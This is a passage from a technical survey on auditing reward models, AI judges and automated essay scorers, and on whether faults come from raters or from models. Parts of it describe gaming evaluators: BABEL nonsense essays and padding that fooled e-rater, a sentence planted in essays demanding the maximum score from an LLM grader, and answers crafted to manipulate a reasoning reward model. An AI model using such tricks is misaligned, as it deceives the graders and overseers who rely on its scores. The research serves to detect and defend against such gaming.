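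The judge may also have been biased toward text from its own family of models. For 11 of the 17 candidates, J(A) was highest when another Claude model, Claude Haiku, had done the rewriting. But Haiku may just have been better at fitting the features in naturally. An auditor could test for bias by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company, or with people.

### Training a model to explain rewards

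In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. The explainer reads a prompt and two scored answers, then names features that may account for the difference. It first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. The team then tested whether adding a suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its reward, and whether removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer reduced its reward. Further training taught the explainer to favour the kinds of suggestions that had passed both tests.

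On new pairs, 38% to 48% of its suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the version of the explainer. GPT-4o's rate was 35% to 38%. A change of any size counts as a pass, so if irrelevant edits moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of them would pass both tests.

A suggestion can also pass for the wrong reason. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and implied that cattle have wings. The edit added a plain opening statement that they cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This made the answer more accurate as well as more direct, so the increase may not have come from directness.

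Removing a feature cleanly seems to be harder than adding one. When a language model edited answers without further help, GPT-5 mini rated the additions 9.4 out of 10 on average and the removals 8.0. He et al. raised the score for removals to 9.3 by first checking that the feature distinguished the two answers and marking the phrases to edit.

The search for quirks used 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. It kept features that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. These features fell into six groups: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, covering extra ground, assertive phrasing and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. For example, changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy" makes the phrasing more assertive. The groups are more specific than "length" or "confidence", but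 they come from few pairs, and in some of those the human choice may have been wrong rather than the reward model's.

He and colleagues then trained the reward model on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs whose rejected answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to features like these rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the features.

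### Testing whether preferences survive rewording

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model stays confident in its choices under ten preset changes. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the answers, for example by translating them or substituting synonyms. For pairs of answers where the better one is known, the paper measures how far each change lowers the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins.

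To check whether an average drop could be due to chance, they randomly reverse the signs of the individual changes many times and count how often the resulting average drop is at least as large as the real one. They also adjust for testing ten changes at once, since one in twenty tests of changes with no effect would otherwise look significant.

On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 reward models became significantly less confident after at least one of the changes. Zang and colleagues write that 21 failed on both kinds of change, but their detailed results show significant drops on both for only 15. Synonyms and translation affected the most models, which suggests that the models rely partly on particular words rather than on meaning.

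Skywork-V2-8B, one of the 26, showed no significant loss of confidence when extra spaces were added around punctuation. But those spaces were in the prompt, so the test couldn't have revealed the triple-space quirk. Putting triple spaces in both answers might not have revealed it either. Reward Auditor can show that a model's preferences are fragile, but it will miss a feature that adds the same amount to both answers' scores, because the gap between them stays the same.

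The fragility seems to matter in training. Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten of the reward models, one on clean data and one on data with similar changes. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But they had picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation.

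| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' search | Prompts by topic, rewriting models and a trusted judge | Features that nobody listed in advance | Quirks that the judge shares |
| RewardExplainer | Scored pairs, human choices and a trained explainer | Features behind particular choices, both good and bad | Quirks that the raters share |
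| Reward Auditor | Pairs with a known better answer and a list of changes | Changes that make the model less sure of the better answer | Unlisted features, and bonuses that apply equally to both answers |

All three methods examine the reward model rather than the people who supplied its labels, and those people may not share its quirks. Raters have probably seen very few answers with three spaces between words, so that quirk more likely arose in the model. Rewarding invented details is more likely to come from human error, since crowdworkers have overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

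## Deciding whether the fault lies in the evaluator or in its model

A model can acquire a fault that none of its evaluators has. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A known formula determined which of two movements was better, so the feedback contained no human error. In one task, the robot had to feed a person with a spoon. A reward model trained on about 52,000 choices predicted new ones with 97.6% accuracy, yet it rewarded moving the spoon past the person's mouth and even behind their head. In most of the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. Rewarding either one fitted the data almost equally well, and the model learned to reward moving the spoon back rather than bringing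 it closer to the mouth.

### How models acquire their own faults

The feeding model had plenty of data but very few examples of spoons behind the head, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Irrelevant inputs make such mistakes more likely. In a second task, a robot arm that should have reached for a target learned to spin instead. It did much better when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds, which the true formula didn't use, from the reward model's inputs.

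Some faults in a reward model predate the feedback it was trained on. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. Both scored one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

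A policy in training can also produce answers unlike any that the raters saw. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots with five reward models fitted to the same human choices. With three of the five, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the raters' data, lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers.

### Showing the pairs to the evaluators

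The strongest test is to have the original evaluators judge the counterfactual pairs that exposed the fault in the model. This measures h(x′) − h(x) directly, whereas the search measured only m(x′) − m(x).

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that a reward model favours answers that open with praise for the user, and prepares 200 new pairs. The model scores the version with praise higher in 160 of them, or 80% (95% confidence interval 74% to 85%). By the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores give that version an average 72% chance of winning. Raters then judge the same pairs, one rater to each pair, in random order.

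| Pairs in which raters choose praise | 95% interval | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 104 (52%) | 45% to 59% | The fault is the model's, since raters have a slight preference at most |
| 120 (60%) | 53% to 67% | Raters have a mild preference and the model exaggerates it |
| 140 (70%) | 63% to 76% | The fault is the raters', and the model reproduces it accurately |
| 60 (30%) | 24% to 37% | The model has the opposite preference to its raters |

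The raters' figure is better compared with the 72% than with the 80%. A model scores a given pair the same way every time, while a rater's single vote is partly chance. If raters had a 70% chance of choosing praise on every pair, a perfect model of them would score the version with praise higher in all 200 pairs. An auditor who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the raters' preference for praise.

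The intervals are valid only if the 200 verdicts are independent. If ten raters judged 20 pairs each, the personal habits of a few could shift the result, and the real uncertainty would be larger. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many pairs.

Even the original raters may behave differently when retested. If strain at work changes what raters reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, raters who favoured a feature when strained could reject it in a follow-up test when rested. The auditor would then blame the model for an error it had learned from the raters.

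### A comparison of models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this test to four reward models and three AI judges, using length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people did in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the 95% intervals for the human figures run from roughly 25% to 44% for length and from 14% to 30% for jargon. The models' consistency can't explain the gaps either, because a faithful model of people who dislike long answers would tend to choose them even less often than those people do.

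With lists, by contrast, the reward models reflected people's own preference. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of these conflicts probably reflect noise in the human votes. On length, the three votes agreed slightly less often than they would by chance. The evidence on vagueness has another weakness because the three judges were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. The participants for the other features were recruited online and were not the raters who produced the training data, so the study compares the models with people in general rather than with those raters.

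### Looking for the pattern in the raw labels

An auditor who can't reach the evaluators can use their original verdicts, taking the pairs in which only one answer has the feature and counting how often that answer won. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that answers with lists won 65.5% of such pairs and answers with jargon won 54.4%.

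The labels agree with the experiment for lists but not for jargon, which people rejected in about four out of five counterfactual pairs. Perhaps jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, and raters chose those answers for their content. The model could then learn to reward jargon even from sound labels. The researchers offer another explanation, which is that a feature is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers. Raters might then accept jargon in everyday work but object to it in a test.

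If the labels show no preference for a feature that the model rewards, this suggests that the fault lies in the model. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, although these overall shares could hide a preference for lists on certain kinds of question. In a task of summarising Reddit posts, the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. The raters themselves seem to have slightly preferred longer summaries in this task.

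Labels can also be too ambiguous to show whether the evaluator or its model is at fault. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. In 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from these marks. In 73% of pairs, both answers received the same marks, which gave no preference. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be close calls on which a second rater would have disagreed with the first. However, yes-or-no marks would miss a clear difference between two helpful answers.

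The other pairs are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had also agreed with it both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed with it both times. The humans may have made mistakes on those pairs, or the two models may share an idea of helpfulness that these humans didn't hold. Revel and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and warn that using language models to assess language models can become circular. New human judgments on a few hundred of the disputed pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

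### Retraining from other starting points

If a fault disappears when the auditor retrains the model on the same labels from a different starting point, the labels alone can't have caused it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same 77,000 preferences and identical settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma version did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then stayed about the same for the last two thirds.

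More feedback reduced the difference, but in their experiments it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more for the Llama and Gemma versions to converge. That number isn't a general threshold, because a version built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma models still differed after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method preserved more of the original language model. These results come mostly from one-word answers, which give a reward model little to judge besides the word itself.

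The way a model arrives at its score can also introduce a fault. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* (2026) describes three reward models trained on identical data, one of which wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Adding a confident closing sentence to an answer raised that model's score by 0.20 standard deviations but didn't raise the other two models' scores. A developer who saw only the reasoning model might have blamed the raters for rewarding confidence.

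A fault that survives retraining is weaker evidence against the evaluators. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models five times each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. But several of them shared the bias toward lists that the labels didn't show. This may be because all five pretraining runs used the same collection of text.

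The auditor has to vary more than the random seed between models. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* all used the same frozen language model and differed only in their final layer, so all ten could have shared a bias from pretraining.

### Tracing a prediction to particular labels

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training label counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used it to find the labels that teach a reward model a bias. The auditor first collects a small set of trusted comparisons in which the better answer lacks the suspect feature. The influence of training label i is then

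influence = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

where L(trusted) is the model's total penalty on the trusted comparisons, ℓᵢ is its penalty on label i, and ∇ is the slope of each penalty as the model's weights change. H describes the curvature of the training penalty and corrects for how easily each weight moves. The influence is positive when learning from the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

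To test the method, the team altered 6.56% of 15,000 labels so that the longer answer won, and in a separate run altered 4.17% so that the more sycophantic answer won. The method ranked an altered label above an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other ways of scoring labels. The trusted set could be as small as 50 comparisons, but it had to resemble the training data. Using comparisons from a different dataset reduced one result to 62%.

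Min and colleagues then searched the unaltered HH-RLHF labels for bias towards length. People re-examined the 100 most suspicious labels and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The evaluators are at least partly responsible if the labels that contribute most to a fault in the model are mostly mistakes, but if those labels look sound, the model has probably generalized incorrectly from them.

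This is the weakest of the four tests, because some labels will always rank highest, even if the fault came from pretraining. The calculation also relies on approximations whose error nobody can check directly in a large model.

| Test | Result that points to the evaluators | Result that points to the model | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators judge the pairs | They share the preference | They lack it or have the opposite one | New raters, new conditions, or conspicuous edits |
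| Raw labels | The feature wins more often among answers of similar quality | It wins no more often than it loses | Features that accompany good work |
| Retraining | The fault appears with every base model | It comes and goes with the base model or seed | Base models with similar pretraining |
| Influence functions | The most influential labels are mistakes | They are sound | Approximation errors, and a ranking that always names some labels |

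### When the trusted judge has the same fault

Many audits save money by using an AI judge in place of people, but this can mislead the auditor. In the sycophancy results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, while the AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. An auditor who trusted those judges would have concluded that agreeing with the user improves an answer.

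Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known better answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

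effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/2.12). Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 4% of pairs, the judges' recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key barely affected their estimate for a panel of ten smaller models, but those models made far more errors of their own, so the check is weak evidence about the leading three.

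*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had a better answer key, with 100 human verdicts on each item. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these items also divided people, so a verdict against the human majority isn't always a mistake. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

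Mixing strong and weak models makes the judges' errors more independent. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, errors by leading models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend checking any panel against a small set of trusted examples. For an audit, these should include human verdicts on the suspect feature, since a judge that is accurate in general can still misjudge it.

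A model is also poor at checking itself. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* asked the reasoning model whether answers were attempts to game its score. Asking this raised its scores for manipulated answers by 0.25 points and for genuine ones by 0.21. A separate small model, trained on about 1,400 examples, ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than a genuine one 97% of the time.

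### Planting faults in simulated raters

With real raters, an auditor never knows the full list of faults and so can't say how many the audit missed. Simulated raters solve this, because the auditor chooses their faults.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (October 2025), Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues used a language model to play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, who scored answers from 0 to 10. Ten AI judges rated the same answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. A small model trained to predict the characters' scores from these ratings explained about 58% of the variance in the scores.

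The team then replaced some of the characters with faulty versions and retrained the model. One fault added random noise of up to three points. Another made a character consistently harsh or generous by up to two points. A third compressed all scores to between 2 and 8. With noise in 30% of the characters, the model still explained more than 50% of the variance. When half of the characters had either of the other faults, it explained less than 40%.

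These results measure how well the model predicts, not whether an audit would find the fault. The two more damaging faults are also less relevant to reward models trained on choices, because a character who adds two points to every answer, or compresses every score by the same rule, would still make nearly all the same choices. A useful test would use a fault that depends on the answer, such as extra points for praise.

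The auditor would give this bonus to some of the simulated raters, collect their choices, fit a new evaluator model and run the whole audit without revealing what the fault is. Repeating this with bonuses of different sizes shows what the audit can detect. Suppose that, in 20 runs at each size, it finds a two-point bonus every time, a one-point bonus 13 times and a half-point bonus four times, and that it reports a praise bonus in one of 20 runs without one. If the same audit then finds nothing in real feedback, the feedback probably has no two-point bonus but could still have a half-point one. Wang and colleagues planted features in the scores of a reward model, which tested only the search. Planting them in the raters also tests whether the fault reaches the evaluator model.

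Min and colleagues ran a small version of such a test with two simulated raters, Bob and the expert Alice. Both judged answers on the same four qualities, including correctness and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The researchers used influence functions and Alice's verdicts on a small set of answers to find the labels where Bob's priorities seemed wrong. Adjusting Bob's weights accordingly raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, while two simpler methods lowered it. The test was easy because both raters gave each answer the same score on each quality and combined the scores in a simple weighted sum.

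Simulated raters may also differ from people in ways that affect the audit. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as both raters and judges is partly circular. If both reward confident writing, for example, the simulation contains a fault that nobody planted, and an audit that reports it will appear to raise a false alarm. Min and colleagues, studying length and sycophancy, started from real human labels and altered a known share of them. This avoids some of the problem, though the original labels still have unknown faults.

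## Automated essay scoring as a model of human graders

Automated essay scorers are among the oldest evaluator models in practical use. Testing companies have fitted them to human graders' marks for decades, and critics have attacked them for almost as long.

### From counted features to language models

Ellis Page described an early system in 1966. It measured 32 features of 276 high school essays, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.65, according to *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020). A computer couldn't judge word choice directly, so Page proposed using the share of words missing from a list of common words as a stand-in. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that automated scorers have hardly moved beyond this idea.

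E-rater is the best-documented example. ETS, the company behind the GRE for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL for learners of English, has used it since 1999. It works in four steps:

1. Human graders score a large set of essays.
2. A program measures about a dozen features of each essay, including grammar errors, sentence variety, word length, word rarity, and the number and length of its sections.
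3. A linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce the graders' scores.
4. The weighted sum of the features becomes the score of each new essay.

This is the method Goldberg applied to psychologists, except that a program measures the cues and the marks are pooled from many graders. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) explains that ETS can also let experts choose the weights. A scorer built that way reveals less about the graders.

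Neural scorers work directly from the essay's words. Current ones are typically language models such as BERT, trained further on scored essays, according to Badola et al. (2026) in *Racial and Ethnic Supgroup Representation in AI-Generated Texts*. A newer approach gives a general chatbot the scoring guide and asks it for a score. If the chatbot has never been given the graders' scores, it is a separate evaluator with its own faults rather than a model of the graders.

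### Quadratic weighted kappa

Developers usually measure agreement between a scorer and a human grader with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

O is the number of essays given score i by the human and score j by the machine, and E is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The weight w is (i − j)²/(N − 1)², where N is the number of possible scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Here are invented results for 100 essays scored from 1 to 3.

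| | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Human gives 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Human gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The scores differ by one point on 30 essays, each with a weight of 0.25, and never by two, so the first sum is 7.5. By chance, the scores would differ by one point on 50 essays and by two on 15, so the second sum is 50 × 0.25 + 15 × 1, or 27.5. QWK is 1 − 7.5/27.5, or 0.73.

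If one of the 20 essays that both scored 1 were replaced with nonsense that the human scored 1 and the machine scored 3, QWK would only fall to 0.69, even though that is the largest error the scale allows. Real exams contain far less nonsense than one essay in a hundred, so a scorer could give top marks to all of it with no visible loss of agreement.

Agreement can also stay high when a scorer relies on a feature that merely accompanies good writing. Students who write well under time pressure tend to write more, so length predicts the graders' marks. Perelman compares this to judging how well-read people are by their bookshelves, which fails when someone buys books for decoration. People have nevertheless used agreement figures to support strong claims. A 2012 University of Akron press release, quoted in Perelman (2024), reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy" for software and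 human graders.

### Writers who set out to fool e-rater

ETS looked for such weaknesses itself. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) invited specialists in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low, and compared e-rater's scores with those of human experts. According to a summary in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the writers found it easier to get an undeservedly high score than an undeservedly low one. Repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get a high score. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a follow-up that later versions of e-rater flag such repetition and send the essay to human graders.

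In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One example is "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" They submitted its essays to a practice website where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Of the 38 scores listed on Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page, sixteen were 6s, eighteen were 5s and four were 4s.

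All 38 essays were equally meaningless, so differences in meaning can't explain their different scores. The four essays that scored 4 had fewer than 540 words each, while every essay that scored 6 had at least 896. Something besides length also affected the scores, since one essay of 998 words scored 5.

ETS confirmed the problem on a larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, which had new measures of grammar and coherence, gave many of the essays lower scores, but still much too high.

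Cahill and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It distinguished BABEL essays from real ones without error on 41,260 test essays. So the features contained enough information to identify the nonsense essays, but a weighted sum couldn't use it, because such a sum gives more credit for rarer words even when they are rarer than in any real essay. In a collection of 434,656 real exam essays, the classifier flagged 90, and human graders had given 89 of these a 1 or declared them unscorable.

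ETS's second defence is that, on the real GRE, a BABEL essay would also have had to impress a person. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how the test used e-rater to check a human grader's score. If the two scores differed too much, another person read the essay.

Perelman replies that nobody would use BABEL in an exam. Students can memorise rare words and pad their essays, and a detector trained on pure nonsense probably won't catch them. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged. That is somewhat reassuring about rare words, but Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

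### Adding, deleting and rewriting text

Neural scorers had similar weaknesses. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested five scorers on altered essays from ASAP, a public collection of school essays with human scores. They changed up to a quarter of each essay by adding song lyrics, false statements or repeated sentences, deleting the opening or ending, garbling the grammar, or shuffling the sentences. They also generated whole essays with BABEL.

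EASE, a scorer with hand-designed features, gave about 82% of the altered essays a higher score than the originals. A neural network called LSTM-MoT did so for only 7%. Kabra and colleagues conclude that no published model withstands these tests, which seems too harsh given LSTM-MoT's result.

The most modern of the five scorers, which used BERT, did worst on BABEL. It gave the nonsense average scores 87% to 97% of the way up the scale, depending on the essay question, even though its developers had trained it to recognise shuffled and off-topic essays. SkipFlow, an older network, placed the same kind of nonsense only 20% to 40% of the way up. All five scorers had learned from the same collection of human marks, so the graders can't account for such large differences.

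*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the scores from two of these networks. On average, SkipFlow needed 31% of an essay's words to come within one point of its original score, and the other network needed about half. Rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score, whereas e-rater gives higher scores for them.

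Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to score altered essays. Most scored them lower than the originals: 92% for added song lyrics, 80% for false statements, 72% for repeated sentences and 69% for shuffled sentences. This suggests that the automated scorers' insensitivity to these changes was a modeling error rather than something learned from human graders. However, the participants weren't the ASAP graders, and they saw the original essay beside the altered one, which made the changes easier to notice. A tired grader reading many essays without the originals might miss shuffled sentences.

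### How newer scorers respond

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) studies a scorer in which language models assess specific features of an answer and a regression combines the results. Some of the old tricks no longer worked on it. Pasting in a second copy of an answer had added 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier scorer, but in this one it lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Answers to the wrong question lost many points. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental still gained 0.17 points. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that makes the test. The answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not hold for essays.

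Language models also made it possible to trick a grader by writing instructions to it. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added a sentence to each essay demanding the maximum score. The grader had no protection against this, and the essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and never less than two. A short-answer grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) rejected more than 90% of empty or manipulative answers. That may be an easier task, since an answer with no content gives a grader little reason to award marks, whereas the essays were real work with an instruction added.

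Memorised templates remain a problem too. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes a detector trained on a single label per answer. The researchers had lost the original, more detailed labels because of a data retention policy, so they couldn't report how often their annotators had agreed.

### Comparing scores by group

An automated scorer can agree well with human graders overall and still score one group higher or lower than they do. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater's scores with human scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups. The main exception was mainland China, where e-rater's scores on one GRE task averaged more than half a point higher than the graders' (0.60 standard deviations). Perelman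 adds that e-rater scored African American candidates lower than human graders did.

Both gaps may exist because e-rater detects some errors better than others. The classroom version found only about 40% of errors with "a" and "the", and Perelman suggests this helps Mandarin speakers. It was better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which would hurt speakers of African American English. But e-rater's scores for candidates from Taiwan, who also speak Mandarin, showed no such gap, so missed errors can't fully explain the gap for mainland China.

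Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, investigated whether the fault lay with e-rater, the graders or both. According to a passage quoted by TOEFL Resources, a test preparation website, the graders said they recognised memorised "shell text" but had been trained to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas. E-rater had no such training and may have given the text too much credit. This suggests the fault lay with e-rater, although the evidence relies on graders' descriptions of their own behaviour. A stricter test would be to have graders mark the same essay with and without its memorised passages.

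Gaps like these measure only model error, m(x) − h(x). Suppose two groups write equally good essays, and graders give the second group half a point less than it deserves. If a scorer learns this bias from their marks, there will be no gap. If the scorer can't detect whatever the graders are reacting to, it will score the second group higher than they do, and the comparison will make it look biased even though it is fairer than the graders. The near-identical averages for most groups therefore don't show that the graders are unbiased.

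### Separating severity from essay quality

Researchers who study human graders have their own names for common faults. Severity is a tendency to give low marks, and central tendency is a reluctance to use either end of the scale. Halo occurs when a grader lets an overall impression affect marks that should be separate, such as giving an essay a high mark for spelling because its argument is appealing.

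The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, separates a grader's severity from the quality of the essays. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the work, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the grader's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k.

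In the simplest case, two graders, A and B, either pass or fail essays on the same task. Leaving out the constants, the log odds of a pass are θ − λ. Suppose both mark the same 100 essays and disagree on 40 of them. A passes 30 that B fails, and B passes ten that A fails. For any essay, the odds of the first kind of disagreement against the second are

e^(θ − λ_A) / e^(θ − λ_B) = e^(λ_B − λ_A)

The essay's quality cancels out, so the disagreements measure only the difference in severity. That difference is ln(30/10), or 1.10, so B's odds of passing any essay are a third of A's. An essay with a 50% chance of passing with A has a 25% chance with B.

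The graders then mark separate batches. A passes 60% of one and B passes 45% of the other. B's odds of passing an essay, 0.45/0.55 or 0.82, correspond to odds of 2.45 with A. If the essays within each batch are about equally good, A would have passed roughly 71% of B's batch, so B's students wrote better essays despite their lower pass rate.

The standard model gives every grader the same steps between scores, so it can't represent a grader who avoids extreme scores. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that can, and others that let graders differ in consistency. To find halo, an auditor checks whether the parts of a grader's spelling and argument marks that the model leaves unexplained rise and fall together. If they do, an overall impression may be influencing both marks.

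*Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit as evidence about the graders, the criteria or the quality being measured, not as a reason to change the model. But if every grader overrates long words, the model will still fit well and will count long words as part of θ.

### Severity and halo in AI graders

Researchers now apply the same formula to AI graders. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people's and language models' ratings of summaries. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000.

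All 12 models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the models differed greatly in severity. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 189 points from every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. The human marks came from practice websites that didn't document who had graded what, so the 219-point spread between models is more certain than any model's distance from a human standard.

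Sunkavalli also used four sets of ASAP essays in English. The two trained graders of each set differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. A range across 11 models is expected to be wider than a gap between two people, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large. Severity also changed between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so if a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 midway through a year, its scores could fall steeply even if its students' writing hadn't got worse.

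Correcting for average severity doesn't remove every error. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human marks as correct, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adding a fixed number of points to its scores, calculated from 100 essays with human marks, reduced this to 10%. But wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, because the model also ranked the essays differently from the human graders.

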